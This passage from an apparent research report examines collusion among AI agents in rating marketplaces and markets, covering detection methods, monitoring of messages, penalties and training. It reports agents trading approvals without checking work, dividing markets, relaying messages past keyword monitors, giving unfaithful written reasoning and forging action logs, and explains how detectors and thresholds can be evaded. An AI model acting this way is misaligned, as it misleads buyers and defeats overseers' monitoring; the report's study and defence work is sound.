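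Two agents could therefore trade favours in such a ranking without voting for each other, by voting against each other's rivals. Each vote would look like an ordinary opinion about two unrelated competitors. Fleisig and colleagues did not test such a trade.

A site that ranks AI models by users' votes could verify voters and look for people whose votes consistently help one model. It could stop users from skipping many comparisons until a useful one appears, and give equal weight to different types of prompt. It could also limit similar entries, though developers often have good reasons to submit several versions of a model.

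The researchers also tried giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. With this weighting, the largest gain from copied competitors fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

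## How well can rings be detected?

Rating rules can limit what a ring gains, but a marketplace must find the ring's members before it can remove them. It can look for agents that return each other's ratings more often than chance would explain, groups whose members rate one another unusually often, accounts that act or write alike, signs of a common owner, and praise that later buyers contradict, though honest agents can produce any of these signals too.

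### How many returned ratings would chance produce?

Some ratings will be mutual even if nobody trades. A researcher can estimate how many by shuffling the network:

1. Pick two ratings at random, such as A's rating of B and C's rating of D.
2. Swap the recipients, so that A rates D and C rates B. Skip the swap if an agent would end up rating itself or rating the same agent twice.
3. Repeat until the network is thoroughly mixed, then record the share of ratings that are mutual.
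4. Do this for 1,000 shuffled networks, say, and compare the results with the real share.

Every agent still gives and receives as many ratings as before. Only the choice of partner becomes random.

Suppose A and B have rated each other, C and D have rated each other, and there are no other ratings. Every rating is mutual, but this is weak evidence of collusion because it could easily happen by chance. If no agent rates itself, there are nine ways for four agents to give and receive one rating each. Three of them consist of two mutual pairs, and the other six contain no mutual ratings. If all nine are equally likely, the expected rate of mutual ratings is 33%, and every rating would be mutual a third of the time.

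For large networks, Zamora-López, Zlatić and colleagues (2007), in *Reciprocity of Networks with Degree Correlations and Arbitrary Degree Sequences*, derive a formula that approximates the result of shuffling. Multiply the number of ratings each agent gives by the number it receives, and add up the products to get S. If L is the total number of ratings, then

expected reciprocity rate = S²/L³.

In a hypothetical marketplace of 100 agents, ten busy agents each give and receive ten ratings, and the other 90 each give and receive two. Then L is 280, S is 10 × 100 + 90 × 4 = 1,360, and the expected rate of mutual ratings is 1,360²/280³ = 8.4%. A simpler baseline ignores differences in activity and divides the 280 ratings by the 9,900 that are possible, which gives 2.8%. If 9% of the real ratings are mutual, the simpler baseline makes agents seem to return ratings about three times as often as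 chance would predict, when the rate is barely above the 8.4% expected from their activity.

Reciprocity above the baseline is also common in networks where nobody is trading favours. In *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks*, Garlaschelli and Loffredo measured reciprocity on a scale where 0 is the simpler chance baseline and 1 means that every link is mutual. Two email networks scored 0.19 and 0.23, and international trade scored between 0.68 and 0.95, depending on the year. People answer emails, and countries often buy from the countries they sell to. On a marketplace, an excess of mutual ratings shows that agents' choices of partner are related, but the reason could be traded favours, a shared speciality or a long business relationship. The test can also miss a pod, because its members mostly help members other than those who helped them.

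### Are dense groups suspicious?

The density of a group is the number of links between its members divided by the number possible. Five agents could give one another 20 ratings, so if they have given 16, the density is 0.8.

Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tested whether density can expose rings of conference reviewers. They used two sets of bids, one from a real AI conference with 596 reviewers and one largely artificial set with 2,483. They assumed all the reviewers were honest, then planted rings by picking reviewers at random and adding bids on one another's papers. They ran several existing detection algorithms to see which could find the planted rings.

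The measure of success was overlap, the number of reviewers in both the real ring and the flagged group divided by the number in either. If an algorithm flags ten reviewers and five belong to a ring of ten, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, no algorithm averaged more than 31% overlap.

Rings are hard to detect partly because honest reviewers in the same field also bid on one another's papers, so many honest groups are dense too. But the algorithms also missed rings that were denser than any honest group of the same size. They were not given the ring's size, so they had to rank small, very dense groups against larger, slightly less dense ones. They found large rings more easily.

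Members of undetected rings could still get assigned to as many as 30% of one another's papers in the first data set and 24% in the second. Jecmen and colleagues conclude that some of this manipulation may be unavoidable however good the algorithm is, because rings of that size and density look the same as honest groups. They suggest adding other information, such as how well each paper matches the reviewer's own work.

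*Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (2017) presents Fraudar, a detector with a proven upper limit on the number of links a fraudulent group can have without being detected. The limit depends on the network. A marketplace could use it to estimate how many ratings a hidden ring could exchange, but not to identify the ring's members.

### What do shared timing and wording show?

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to find coordinated accounts. Software scores how similar each pair of accounts is, links the most similar pairs and looks for clusters. In data from 11 million tweets about the 2019 UK general election, researchers labelled accounts as coordinated if they were linked by a similarity score in the top 1%. Some scores will always be in the top 1%, so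 this rule would flag accounts even if nobody had coordinated. Di Marco and colleagues stress that the label does not mean an account is fake, and that people often converge on the same posts without arranging to, as when a hashtag goes viral.

AI agents have even more reasons to act alike without colluding. They may run on the same model, or follow the same checklist at the same intervals, as agents on Moltbook did. Near-identical names and posts, like those of the account families on Moltbook, are better evidence of a single operator than of a ring.

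Even a careful test of timing can miss coordination. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board, posting about 18,000 times to share task answers and other information. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) examined pairs of edits made to the same page within a short time. The test counted the pairs that came from two different agents, then shuffled the agents' names and counted again.

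The first test's apparently strong evidence of coordination (p = 0.0005) came from a mistake. Murtuza had kept only the 2,286,667 pairs of edits by different agents, so no shuffled count could exceed the real one. The corrected test gave the opposite result. Edits close together in time came from the same agent more often than expected by chance, presumably because agents often edited a page several times in a row.

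The wording of the page revisions revealed coordination that the timing had not. About 32% of the revisions contained language typical of relayed messages, such as "relay", "cohort" and references to numbered rounds. An earlier search for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33 of the 13,692 revisions, so a monitor that looks for the wrong words can miss almost all such messages. These agents were sharing answers, not endorsements, and they may all have had one operator.

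### Can ownership and later ratings settle the question?

Signs of common ownership, such as a shared funder, point to Sybil accounts, but they cannot prove that a ring exists, because a ring needs separate operators.

Later buyers' ratings can show whether praise was deserved. Suppose B gives A an average of 4.9 stars, and 16 later buyers with no connection to either give A an average of 3.9. If buyers' ratings typically vary by about one star, the standard error of the 16 buyers' average is 1/√16 = 0.25 stars. The one-star gap is four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

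B may be generous to every seller, so the marketplace should also check B's ratings of other sellers. If B rates all of them about a star higher than other buyers do, the gap isn't evidence that B favours A. If B is generous only to A, favouritism is more likely, though A may have done better work for a regular customer.

This signal identifies overrated work whatever the cause, and overrated work is what matters most to buyers. But it appears only after buyers have paid for that work. On Amazon, for example, one-star reviews increased once sellers stopped buying fake reviews. It also misses a ring whose members do good work and use traded ratings only to get ahead of equally good competitors.

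### How did detectors do against careful colluders?

Researchers rarely know who colluded at a real conference, so they usually cannot check whether a detector is right. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (2022) contains bids from a mock conference where participants bid first as honest reviewers and then as colluders, so researchers know which bids were collusive. Xing and Brian used this dataset to help set up a simulated conference, in which they tested four kinds of detector.

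Each detector's F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged reviewers who are colluders, and recall, the share of colluders who are flagged.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0 if a detector catches no colluders and 1 if it catches every colluder with no false alarms. In the simulation, 5% of reviewers colluded, and Xing and Brian set each detector to flag 5% of the honest reviewers by mistake. The table shows the best score each detector achieved against any bidding strategy. The last column converts that score into the number of colluders caught out of 50 in a pool of 1,000 reviewers.

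| What the detector looks for | Best F1 | Colluders caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual bids | 0.127 | 7 |
| Dense groups | 0.216 | 12 |
| Short loops, such as two reviewers with each other's papers | 0.322 | 19 |
| Assignments or reviews that are odd for that reviewer | 0.085 | 4 |

In each case the detector would also flag about 48 honest reviewers, so even a detector that caught all 50 colluders would score only 0.68. Flagging 5% of all reviewers at random would catch two or three colluders and score 0.05, so the last detector was barely better than chance.

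The best score, 0.322, was partly luck. The detector achieved it against colluders who hid their trades among many ordinary bids. Some of those bids happened to form loops with honest authors, which helped the detector flag the colluders but didn't reveal their partners. An honest reviewer who bids widely would attract suspicion in the same way.

Colluders could escape detection without being careful. Against pairs who bid on each other's papers, the best detector scored 0.156, equivalent to catching about 8 in 50. The partners worked in similar fields, so a bid on a partner's paper looked like any other bid. The detectors also performed poorly against rings of three or more, and against favours that went in only one direction at a given conference.

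Xing and Brian argue that combining bids, scores, assignments and authorship would work better because hiding one signal can strengthen another, but they did not test a combined detector. In its best case, the loop detector flagged more than a third of the colluders, well above the detection rate of about 15% at which trading is no longer worthwhile in their model. But most of the people it flagged were honest, so a conference could not punish people on that evidence.

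### Why would most alarms be false?

False alarms become a bigger problem when rings are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 agents, 1% of them in rings, and a detector catches 80% of the ring members but wrongly flags 5% of the other agents. It would flag 80 ring members and 495 other agents, so about 86% of the flagged agents would not belong to a ring.

| | In a ring | Not in a ring | Total |
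|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged agents, or 14%, belong to a ring. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most 80 of the 9,900 honest agents, or 0.8%.

The F1 score in this example is 0.24, lower than the 0.322 in the conference simulation, although this detector catches a much larger share of colluders and makes mistakes at the same rate. The score is lower because colluders are five times rarer here, so F1 scores from studies with different shares of colluders cannot be compared directly.

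A second test can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave 64 ring members and about 25 honest agents flagged, so 72% of the flags would be correct. But honest agents that often work together will also rate each other often, belong to a dense group and be active at similar times. Tests based on these signals will tend to flag the same honest agents, so combining them helps much less than in this calculation.

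### Would reading agents' messages help?

A message offering five stars for five stars would be the best evidence of a deal. But agents may discuss a plan and not carry it out, or help each other without discussing it.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied both possibilities in teams of agents with a shared goal. In one setting, the agents discuss their skills and workloads on a public message board, then each chooses a software task. The team scores well if it completes important tasks efficiently and no two agents choose the same one.

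The researchers ran the game with 19 models, first with only the public board. They then gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel as well, without suggesting collusion. In a third version, they also told the two agents to maximise their combined reward.

To measure collusion in actions, they used regret, the reward an agent missed by not making its best choice:

regret = best reward the agent could have had, given the others' choices − its actual reward

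coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

If the pair missed 1 point each on average and the others missed 4, the coalition advantage is 3. Another language model, GPT-5.4, measured collusion in conversation by reading the messages and scoring them from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 5.

| Change compared with the public board alone | Private channel only | Private channel and told to favour the pair |
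|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The private channel alone made conversations look more collusive, raising the average message score by 0.51 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71), but it did not reliably change what agents did. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, and about half of the 19 models would show some rise by chance. Agents running on Kimi K2 gained little even when the researchers told them to collude and let them choose first, and they passed up better options.

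There is weaker evidence for the reverse, where agents collude in their actions but show little sign of it in their messages. With GPT-4.1 mini, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18 over 50 repeated games, while the message score rose by only 0.13. But the researchers chose this model for the longer test because it had already shown a large effect, and the interval for the increase in advantage extends almost to zero (0.07 to 4.30).

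Some of the suspicious conversation may also have been ordinary teamwork, since two agents that privately agree to take different tasks may be helping the whole team avoid duplication. Nakamura and colleagues asked three people to rate 36 conversations. The language model agreed with their consensus about as well as one person agreed with the other two, but the three often disagreed on harder questions, such as whether agents were planning to manipulate others.

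Monitoring did help when agents had orders to collude. In a separate test, a language model read the private channel and posted any coalition planning on the public board. The average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

A marketplace would find this approach harder to use. The regret measure requires a known reward for every possible choice, and the researchers already knew which two agents might be colluding. A marketplace would first have to find the pair and might not have access to the messages.

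### Why might there be no message to find?

Agents can trade high ratings without ever discussing them. Suppose the data-checking agent records in its private notes that the translation agent is a good customer who always gives five stars. When it next rates a translation, it reads the note and gives five stars in return. If the translation agent does the same, a search of their messages would find only job requests and deliveries.

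An operator could read its own agent's notes and reasoning, but these can mislead too. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared what nine models wrote with how they set prices. The most collusive model openly stated its intention to cooperate, but its written reasoning did not accurately reflect how it set its prices. The model whose written reasoning was most accurate also kept prices above the competitive level. An accurate account of an agent's reasoning may therefore contain nothing that looks like collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* found that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so written threats can be empty too.

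### What experiments could a platform run?

A platform could adapt the tests proposed earlier for a simulated marketplace, starting by hiding the seller's name for a random half of the jobs. Suppose B gives A an average of 4.9 stars when it can see A's name and 4.2 when it cannot, while B's ratings of other sellers fall only from 4.3 to 4.2. B then rates A higher partly because it knows who A is, which may reflect collusion or simply trust in a familiar seller.

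The platform could test whether B is repaying A for its ratings by delaying a random selection of A's ratings of B and checking whether B becomes less generous to A but not to other sellers. If B's ratings of A do not change, the two accounts may still belong to one operator, who benefits from B's praise of A whether or not A returns it.

The platform should run this test in both directions. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, agents trained against a rival that copied their prices learned to keep prices high, but never punished a rival that cut its prices. Similarly, A might keep endorsing B only because B would otherwise stop endorsing A, yet never retaliate if B did stop. The test would then expose the arrangement if the platform withheld A's ratings from B, but not if it withheld B's ratings from A.

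The same study shows why such tests need controls. When identical copies of a market were run, models on the researchers' own computers gave the same answer in 94–98% of cases, but models reached through OpenAI's servers did so in only 23–45%. A single lower rating after a delay therefore proves little. The researchers also told some agents to punish, to check that their method could detect it. A platform could run the same check with test agents that it instructs to repay ratings.

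These experiments are better at estimating how common trading is than at proving that a particular pair trades. Suppose B normally gives A five stars 90% of the time, but only 60% of the time when the platform delays A's ratings. The platform would need about 30 ratings with a delay and 30 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. Few pairs deal with each other that often, but a platform could combine the results from hundreds of pairs.

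Delays also hurt honest agents. A new seller with three ratings could lose work if the platform withheld one of them for a month. The platform could reduce this harm by testing only agents with many ratings, keeping delays short, and publishing the withheld ratings afterwards. It should also tell operators that it runs such tests, though not when.

Punishing flagged agents immediately would do more damage, especially to those that have good reasons to work together often. If the translation agent regularly needs its figures checked and the data-checking agent needs documents translated, banning either would take customers away from an honest business. Jecmen and colleagues suggest a milder response for conferences, which could stop suspected colluders from reviewing one another's papers without accusing anyone. A marketplace could similarly give less weight to ratings between two flagged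 agents while it investigates. The pair would keep their ratings from other customers and could continue working together.

The marketplace could then have independent evaluators recheck some of the flagged agents' work. At $1 a job, rechecking ten jobs for each of the 575 flagged agents in the earlier example would cost $5,750, or about $72 for each ring member among them. The rechecks would clear most honest partners, because their work deserves its ratings. They would also clear ring members who do good work, so the marketplace would mainly catch those whose traded ratings mislead buyers about quality.

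## Can agents be trained or managed not to trade?

Suppose an operator finds that two of its agents have been approving each other's work without checking it. The operator could stop rewarding the approvals, punish them, replace one of the agents or erase the agents' memories. It could also try to prevent the problem with instructions, deposits or training.

### What works once agents have the habit?

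*Sticky Collusion* (October 2026) compares these responses in a shorter version of the game, in which two agents check each other's code. The agents should always reject, because the log the rule requires never fits in a message. Each pair played for rewards until there had been two episodes in which both agents accepted. The researcher then saved their memories and restarted the pair from that point many times, changing one thing each time.

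The study used 45 saved pairs, 15 from each of three models, and 1,325 runs in total. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
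| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories erased, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ending the reward did little to stop agents approving each other's work, even when they knew it had ended. Pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement stopped no sooner than the others. But the agents lost nothing by continuing, because accepting and rejecting both earned zero once the reward had stopped. An agent does lose something by endorsing a competitor, so a habit of trading endorsements might fade faster. The effect of telling agents also depended on the task. In a small trial with database searches instead of code, five GPT-6 Luna pairs approved each other in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward stopped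 without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when they were told. An operator that changes its incentives should therefore announce the change, but also check whether the agents change their behaviour.

The unexplained penalty was a weak test of punishment. When a partner's work was correct, an agent earned 0 points whether it accepted the work (10 points minus the 10-point penalty) or rejected it. Rejecting was better only when the work was wrong, which was 13% of the time in the runs by Luo and colleagues. A larger penalty might have worked. Adding a message that named the violation made the same penalty much more effective for GPT-6 Luna, so an operator that penalizes an agent should tell it why.

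Replacing one agent ended mutual approval only if the reward had also stopped, and then only because the newcomer always rejected. The agent that stayed still accepted most of the newcomer's work without the log. If the reward continued, the newcomer usually learned to accept too. Among GPT-6 Luna pairs, mutual approval formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. When the newcomer was a different model, mutual approval still formed again in 69 of 90 runs. An operator should therefore change the incentive before replacing an agent.

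Erasing both the agents' past messages and their private notes worked for every model. Deleting only the messages ended mutual approval between GPT-6 Luna agents, reduced it to 45% for Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek. Deleting only the notes had little effect on any of them. Erasing both also destroys useful knowledge, such as which suppliers do good work.

Letting old memories expire may be a compromise. In one test, five GPT-6 Luna pairs could remember only their last five episodes. After the reward stopped, they approved each other in 24% of the first five episodes and in none of the next five. With full memories, the rate stayed at 72%. Expiry would not work while the reward continued, because each new approval would replace an old one in memory.

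The most reliable fix removed the reason for breaking the rule. The researcher told the agents that complete logs would now fit into a message, then planted faults in one agent's work. Agents with a habit of approving work accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, and agents with no memory never did. A marketplace could similarly let a buyer's agent run a seller's tests before rating the work. This would help with agents that approve work because checking is difficult, but less with a ring, whose members gain from the ratings whether or not they can check the work.

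### Do enforced rules work better than instructions?

An operator could tell its agents not to collude. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared this instruction with an enforced rule in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms run by language models sold two goods, and could avoid competing if each concentrated on a different one.

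The researchers ran each of three versions of the market 90 times. The first had no rule against collusion, and the second prohibited it in the prompt. In the third, a program checked for signs of market division, such as one firm dominating a good. It issued a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms that resumed competing could earn relief from their fines.

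| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe market division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe market division | 71% | 69% | 24% |

The prompt made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini firms divided the market more when they had it. The enforced rule worked much better, but mostly by correcting firms rather than deterring them. The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. It also sent the firms a notice each round with their status and how to recover it. Some of the improvement may have come from this repeated feedback, which the firms with only a prompt did not get.

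Instructions do sometimes work. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, their prices fell almost to cost. The same model therefore responded in opposite ways to two prompts against collusion, possibly because a seller can easily see that charging less would stop price fixing, whereas dividing a market can look like ordinary specialisation. Repaying a good rating can likewise look like ordinary courtesy, so an instruction against trading endorsements would need to be specific. Agents might also overcorrect and stop giving deserved endorsements, much as the pricing agents gave up nearly all their profit.

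In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) compared a warning with a hidden penalty in the pricing game that Fish and colleagues used. With the prompt that emphasised profitability, DeepSeek-V3.1 agents' prices were on average 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24%. A penalty for high prices reduced it to 8%, although the agents saw only their lower profits and not the penalty formula. Each condition had only seven runs, so the gap between the warning and the penalty is uncertain. The penalty also required knowing the competitive price, whereas a marketplace rarely knows what rating a job deserves.

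Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for how large a penalty must be. If p is the chance of a penalty, S is its size and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for one round, collusion stops paying when

pS ≥ Δπ.

Suppose trading endorsements earns an agent $2 a week, and a marketplace runs the detector from the earlier example weekly, catching 80% of ring members and wrongly flagging 5% of honest agents. A fine of $2 / 0.8 = $2.50 would cancel the expected gain from trading. But with 100 ring members among 10,000 agents, ring members would pay a total of 80 × $2.50 = $200 a week and honest agents would pay 495 × $2.50 = $1,237.50, so the marketplace would need better evidence before fining anyone.

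### Could deposits turn partners against each other?

A member of a ring has better evidence than any outside detector. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for robots and other physical agents in which each agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that reports collusion receives a reward, and the agents it exposes pay a penalty. Any person or agent making a report must pay a further deposit, which is forfeited if the report is false. Cryptography hides the reporter's identity, and a smart contract pays the reward for about $0.30 in fees. In simulations and tests with physical machines, the scheme led agents to report their partners, and the system performed about as well as one without collusion.

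On a marketplace, the reward would have to exceed what the reporter gives up. In the earlier donation game, receiving an endorsement was worth 10 and giving one lowered the giver's payoff by 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, trading forever is worth (10 − 2)/(1 − 0.9) = 80. An agent that reports its partner after taking one last endorsement and giving none gets 10 plus the reward, so the reward must be more than 70. With a discount factor of 0.5, trading is worth 16, so the reward need only exceed 6. Rewards would therefore work best against short partnerships.

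Liu and colleagues point out that colluders can respond by demanding a deposit of their own from each member, which the member loses if it reports the others. If each deposit is 50, the reward in the first example has to exceed 120.

The reward must not exceed the penalty on the accused. Otherwise, one operator could open two accounts, stage a trade between them and profit by having one report the other. To cover that penalty, each agent might have to deposit more than 70 to join, or more than seven times the value of an endorsement. That would keep out many honest newcomers.

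An agent could also trade ratings for months and report its partner only when the partnership was about to end. Liu and colleagues recognise this problem. The marketplace could reduce it by deleting all the traded ratings, including those the reporter received.

Reports work best against stated agreements, because the reporter can show the messages. If two agents repay each other without discussing it, there are no messages to show. Sybil accounts would have no reason to report one another.

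### Can penalties and guarantees keep sellers honest?

A marketplace could punish the poor work that traded ratings hide, rather than the trading itself. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that write product listings. Even when told to be honest, agents under pressure to win sales made up product features in 63% to 80% of listings.

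The marketplace in their simulation could not check the claims, but it could count complaints. Each seller's reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1. If D is the share of sales that lead to complaints, the seller's reputation falls each round by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The threshold τ, about 7.5% in the simulation, allows for mistaken complaints, so a seller with complaints on 5% of sales loses nothing. The term λr, with λ at about 3.6, makes the penalty larger for well-regarded sellers, because buyers examine their claims less closely. For the same complaints, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6/1.72 = 2.7 times as much as one with a reputation of 0.2.

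The penalty protected buyers by sending them away from dishonest sellers. The agents also made up fewer claims when doing so lost them sales, but the researchers had reminded them to think about their behaviour whenever their reputation fell. Operators would have to add such a reminder, and an operator that profits from false claims has little reason to.

This reputation depends only on complaints, so ring members have no praise to trade, but they could still manipulate it. A seller with 10 complaints from 100 sales has a complaint rate of 10%. If its partners make 40 more small purchases without complaining, the rate falls to 7.1% (10/140) and the penalty disappears. Weighting complaints by the amount paid would make this more expensive. Ring members could also file false complaints about their competitors.

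Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, studied warrants, which are guarantees that a seller backs by putting money into escrow when it describes a product. A buyer who receives something worse can pay a small fee to challenge the seller and collect the escrowed money. In their simulated market of GPT-4o agents, sellers exploited a system that relied on ratings alone, and enforcing warrants reduced the deception.

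For example, suppose a job sells for $10, good work costs the seller $6 and poor work costs $2. An honest seller earns $4, while a dishonest one earns $8 unless a successful challenge makes it forfeit $8 held in escrow, which leaves it with nothing. If x is the chance of a successful challenge, the dishonest seller's average profit is 8 − 8x dollars, so dishonesty pays better than honesty only when x is below 50%.

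A warrant protects a buyer even if every rating is false, as long as someone can verify the work afterwards. Like the rechecks described earlier, it does nothing about a ring whose members do good work.

A marketplace could adapt the idea by asking raters to stake money on their positive ratings. Suppose a traded five-star rating is worth two cents to the agent that gives it, and the marketplace rechecks one rated job in 100. To deter the trade, the rater would have to risk losing at least $2 on each five-star rating of poor work. Many honest buyers would stop rating if a difference of opinion could cost them $2 on a one-cent job.

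### What does Agent Bazaar train agents to do?

All of these measures need someone to run them, but training could change how agents respond when nobody is watching. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters to act as a careful buyer in a used-car market. One operator ran several of the twelve seller accounts and advertised poor cars as good ones. Whenever the rating of one of these accounts fell below 0.3, the operator replaced it with a new account that started at 0.8.

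After training, the buyer recognised 92% of the operator's accounts, up from 88%. This gain is small, and the rate had moved between 87% and 95% during training. However, the task also became harder because the researchers increased the number of fraudulent accounts from three to about seven as the buyer improved. The other agents ran on an unchanged copy of the original model. Karten and colleagues did not test the buyer against sellers that adapt to it, as a real fraudster would.

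The experiment does not show whether training would help against a ring. Only buyers gave ratings, based on how well each car matched its description, and buyers had nothing to gain by overrating a seller.

The researchers also trained sellers to keep their prices above cost when competitors undercut them, because price wars had driven many firms into bankruptcy. Prices settled at about $2 for a product that cost $1. An agent that refuses to follow price cuts may save its competitors when a market is close to collapse, but in a healthy market it could help keep prices high at buyers' expense.

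Karten and colleagues compare models using the Economic Alignment Score, which combines firm survival, steady prices, resistance to fraud and profit. No part of the score falls when sellers overcharge, so a stable cartel could score well. The trained model scored 0.79, up from 0.47, and ranked first out of 20, but the other models had not been trained in these markets. The score is useful for comparing resistance to market crashes and fraud, but it does not measure collusion.

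### Can training stop unearned approval?

Luo and colleagues come closer to the problem with PROVE, a training method for agents that check each other's work. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 192 games of six episodes each. The agents still saw the rewards that normally lead to mutual approval. Behind the scenes, however, the training strengthened or weakened each verdict according to a different set of points:

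| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

An agent therefore gains nothing by guessing. When the log can be sent, the agent does better by obtaining it and judging the work correctly than by always rejecting.

The researchers also show why it is harder to train agents by punishing only the approval of bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting wrong work. If a share p of the work is correct, accepting everything is the better strategy whenever

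λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The extra penalty has to exceed 11 when 87% of the work is correct, 36 at 95%, and 196 at 99%. It has to rise because agents lose less by approving one another's work unseen as they get better at their jobs.

In games of ten episodes that the model had not practised on, training reduced from 65% to 1% the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log. Agents were still about as good at their own tasks, because the researchers trained them on those too. In an earlier comparison, success at those tasks fell to 81% without this part of the training, compared with 87% with it.

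After training, the agents still accepted 92% of the time when the complete log arrived, the same rate as before. They also rejected 70% of wrong work, up from 25%, so they had not simply learned to refuse everything. Mutual approval occurred in at most 1.7% of episodes when the rule was reworded or the length of messages changed. The trained agents also mostly avoided trading approvals when their partner was untrained.

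The agents' private notes suggest what changed. Before training, agents argued for relaxing the rule in 78% of the notes they wrote after being told a rejection was wrong, and they acted on most of those arguments. After training, they argued for it in 32% of such notes and rarely acted on it.

This is good evidence that training can stop agents from approving work without checking it, but not yet that it can stop them from trading endorsements, because the agents were not competing and mostly did not depend on each other's favours. The method also needs a rule that software can check, such as running a program's tests before rating it. Software can confirm that a buyer opened a translation, but not that the translation deserved five stars. For work like that, researchers would need a sample of jobs that people or reliable evaluators had already judged.

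### How could training make things worse?

PROVE rewards agents for having evidence, whereas rewarding them for avoiding a detector could teach them to hide their trading. If the detector flags agents that return five-star ratings within a day, training against it might produce agents that wait two days, give four and a half stars or return the favour through a third agent. The detector would then flag fewer rings, but the ratings would be no more accurate.

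The enforced rule in the Cournot market had a similar weakness. To qualify for relief from its fines, firms had to keep a measure of market concentration at or below 0.65. That limit allows two firms to split each good 77–23. With the costs and demand that Lin and colleagues used in the original version of this market, competing firms would split each good about 64–36, so firms could divide the market to some extent and still qualify. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds, but do not report whether any did.

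Researchers can check whether training has stopped agents from trading ratings or only taught them to hide it by keeping at least one detector out of training and using it only to test the finished agents. Comparing ratings with an independent assessment of the work is better, because an agent cannot improve that result just by hiding which agents it trades with.

Training agents not to make explicit deals could leave most of the problem in place. In *Sticky Collusion*, only 9 of the 45 pairs had made such a deal, so preventing deals alone would have left the other 36 colluding. Training should therefore penalise undeserved ratings whether or not the agents have discussed them.

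Agents trained to demand evidence might also learn to fake it. Luo and colleagues note that agents in a July 2026 security incident at OpenAI had forged records of their own actions. A ring member could send its partner a convincing log of work it never did, giving the partner the evidence it needed to approve the work. Luo and colleagues suggest using logs that agents cannot edit, or digital signatures from the agents' tools.

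### How can training spare honest cooperation?

Training agents never to return favours would be a mistake. In Zhu and colleagues' donation games, reputation led reasoning models to help strangers. RepuNet, a 2025 framework in which language-model agents form reputations from their own dealings and gossip, also kept cooperation from collapsing in simulations. An agent that ignored how others behaved would be easy to exploit, and cheats would do as well as honest agents.

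Likewise, on a marketplace, if the data-checking agent does excellent work, the translation agent should keep hiring it and giving it five stars, even if the data-checking agent does the same in return. Training and management should aim to remove endorsement that does not depend on quality.

To test for this, researchers could run the marketplace experiment proposed earlier, both before and after training. In that experiment, a partner randomly gives the agent either five stars or no rating. Researchers would count the agent's five-star ratings for good and bad work separately. To measure honest cooperation, they would also give the agent chances to share a useful glossary when sharing puts it at a slight disadvantage. Some of its partners would have shared with others before, and some would have refused.

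The percentages in this table are invented, to show how the results could differ:

| | Before training | Successful training | Excessive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars for bad work, partner gave no rating | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Five stars for bad work, partner gave five stars | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Five stars for good work, partner gave no rating | 70% | 90% | 30% |
| Five stars for good work, partner gave five stars | 95% | 90% | 30% |
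| Shares with partners that shared with others | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Shares with partners that refused | 20% | 20% | 20% |

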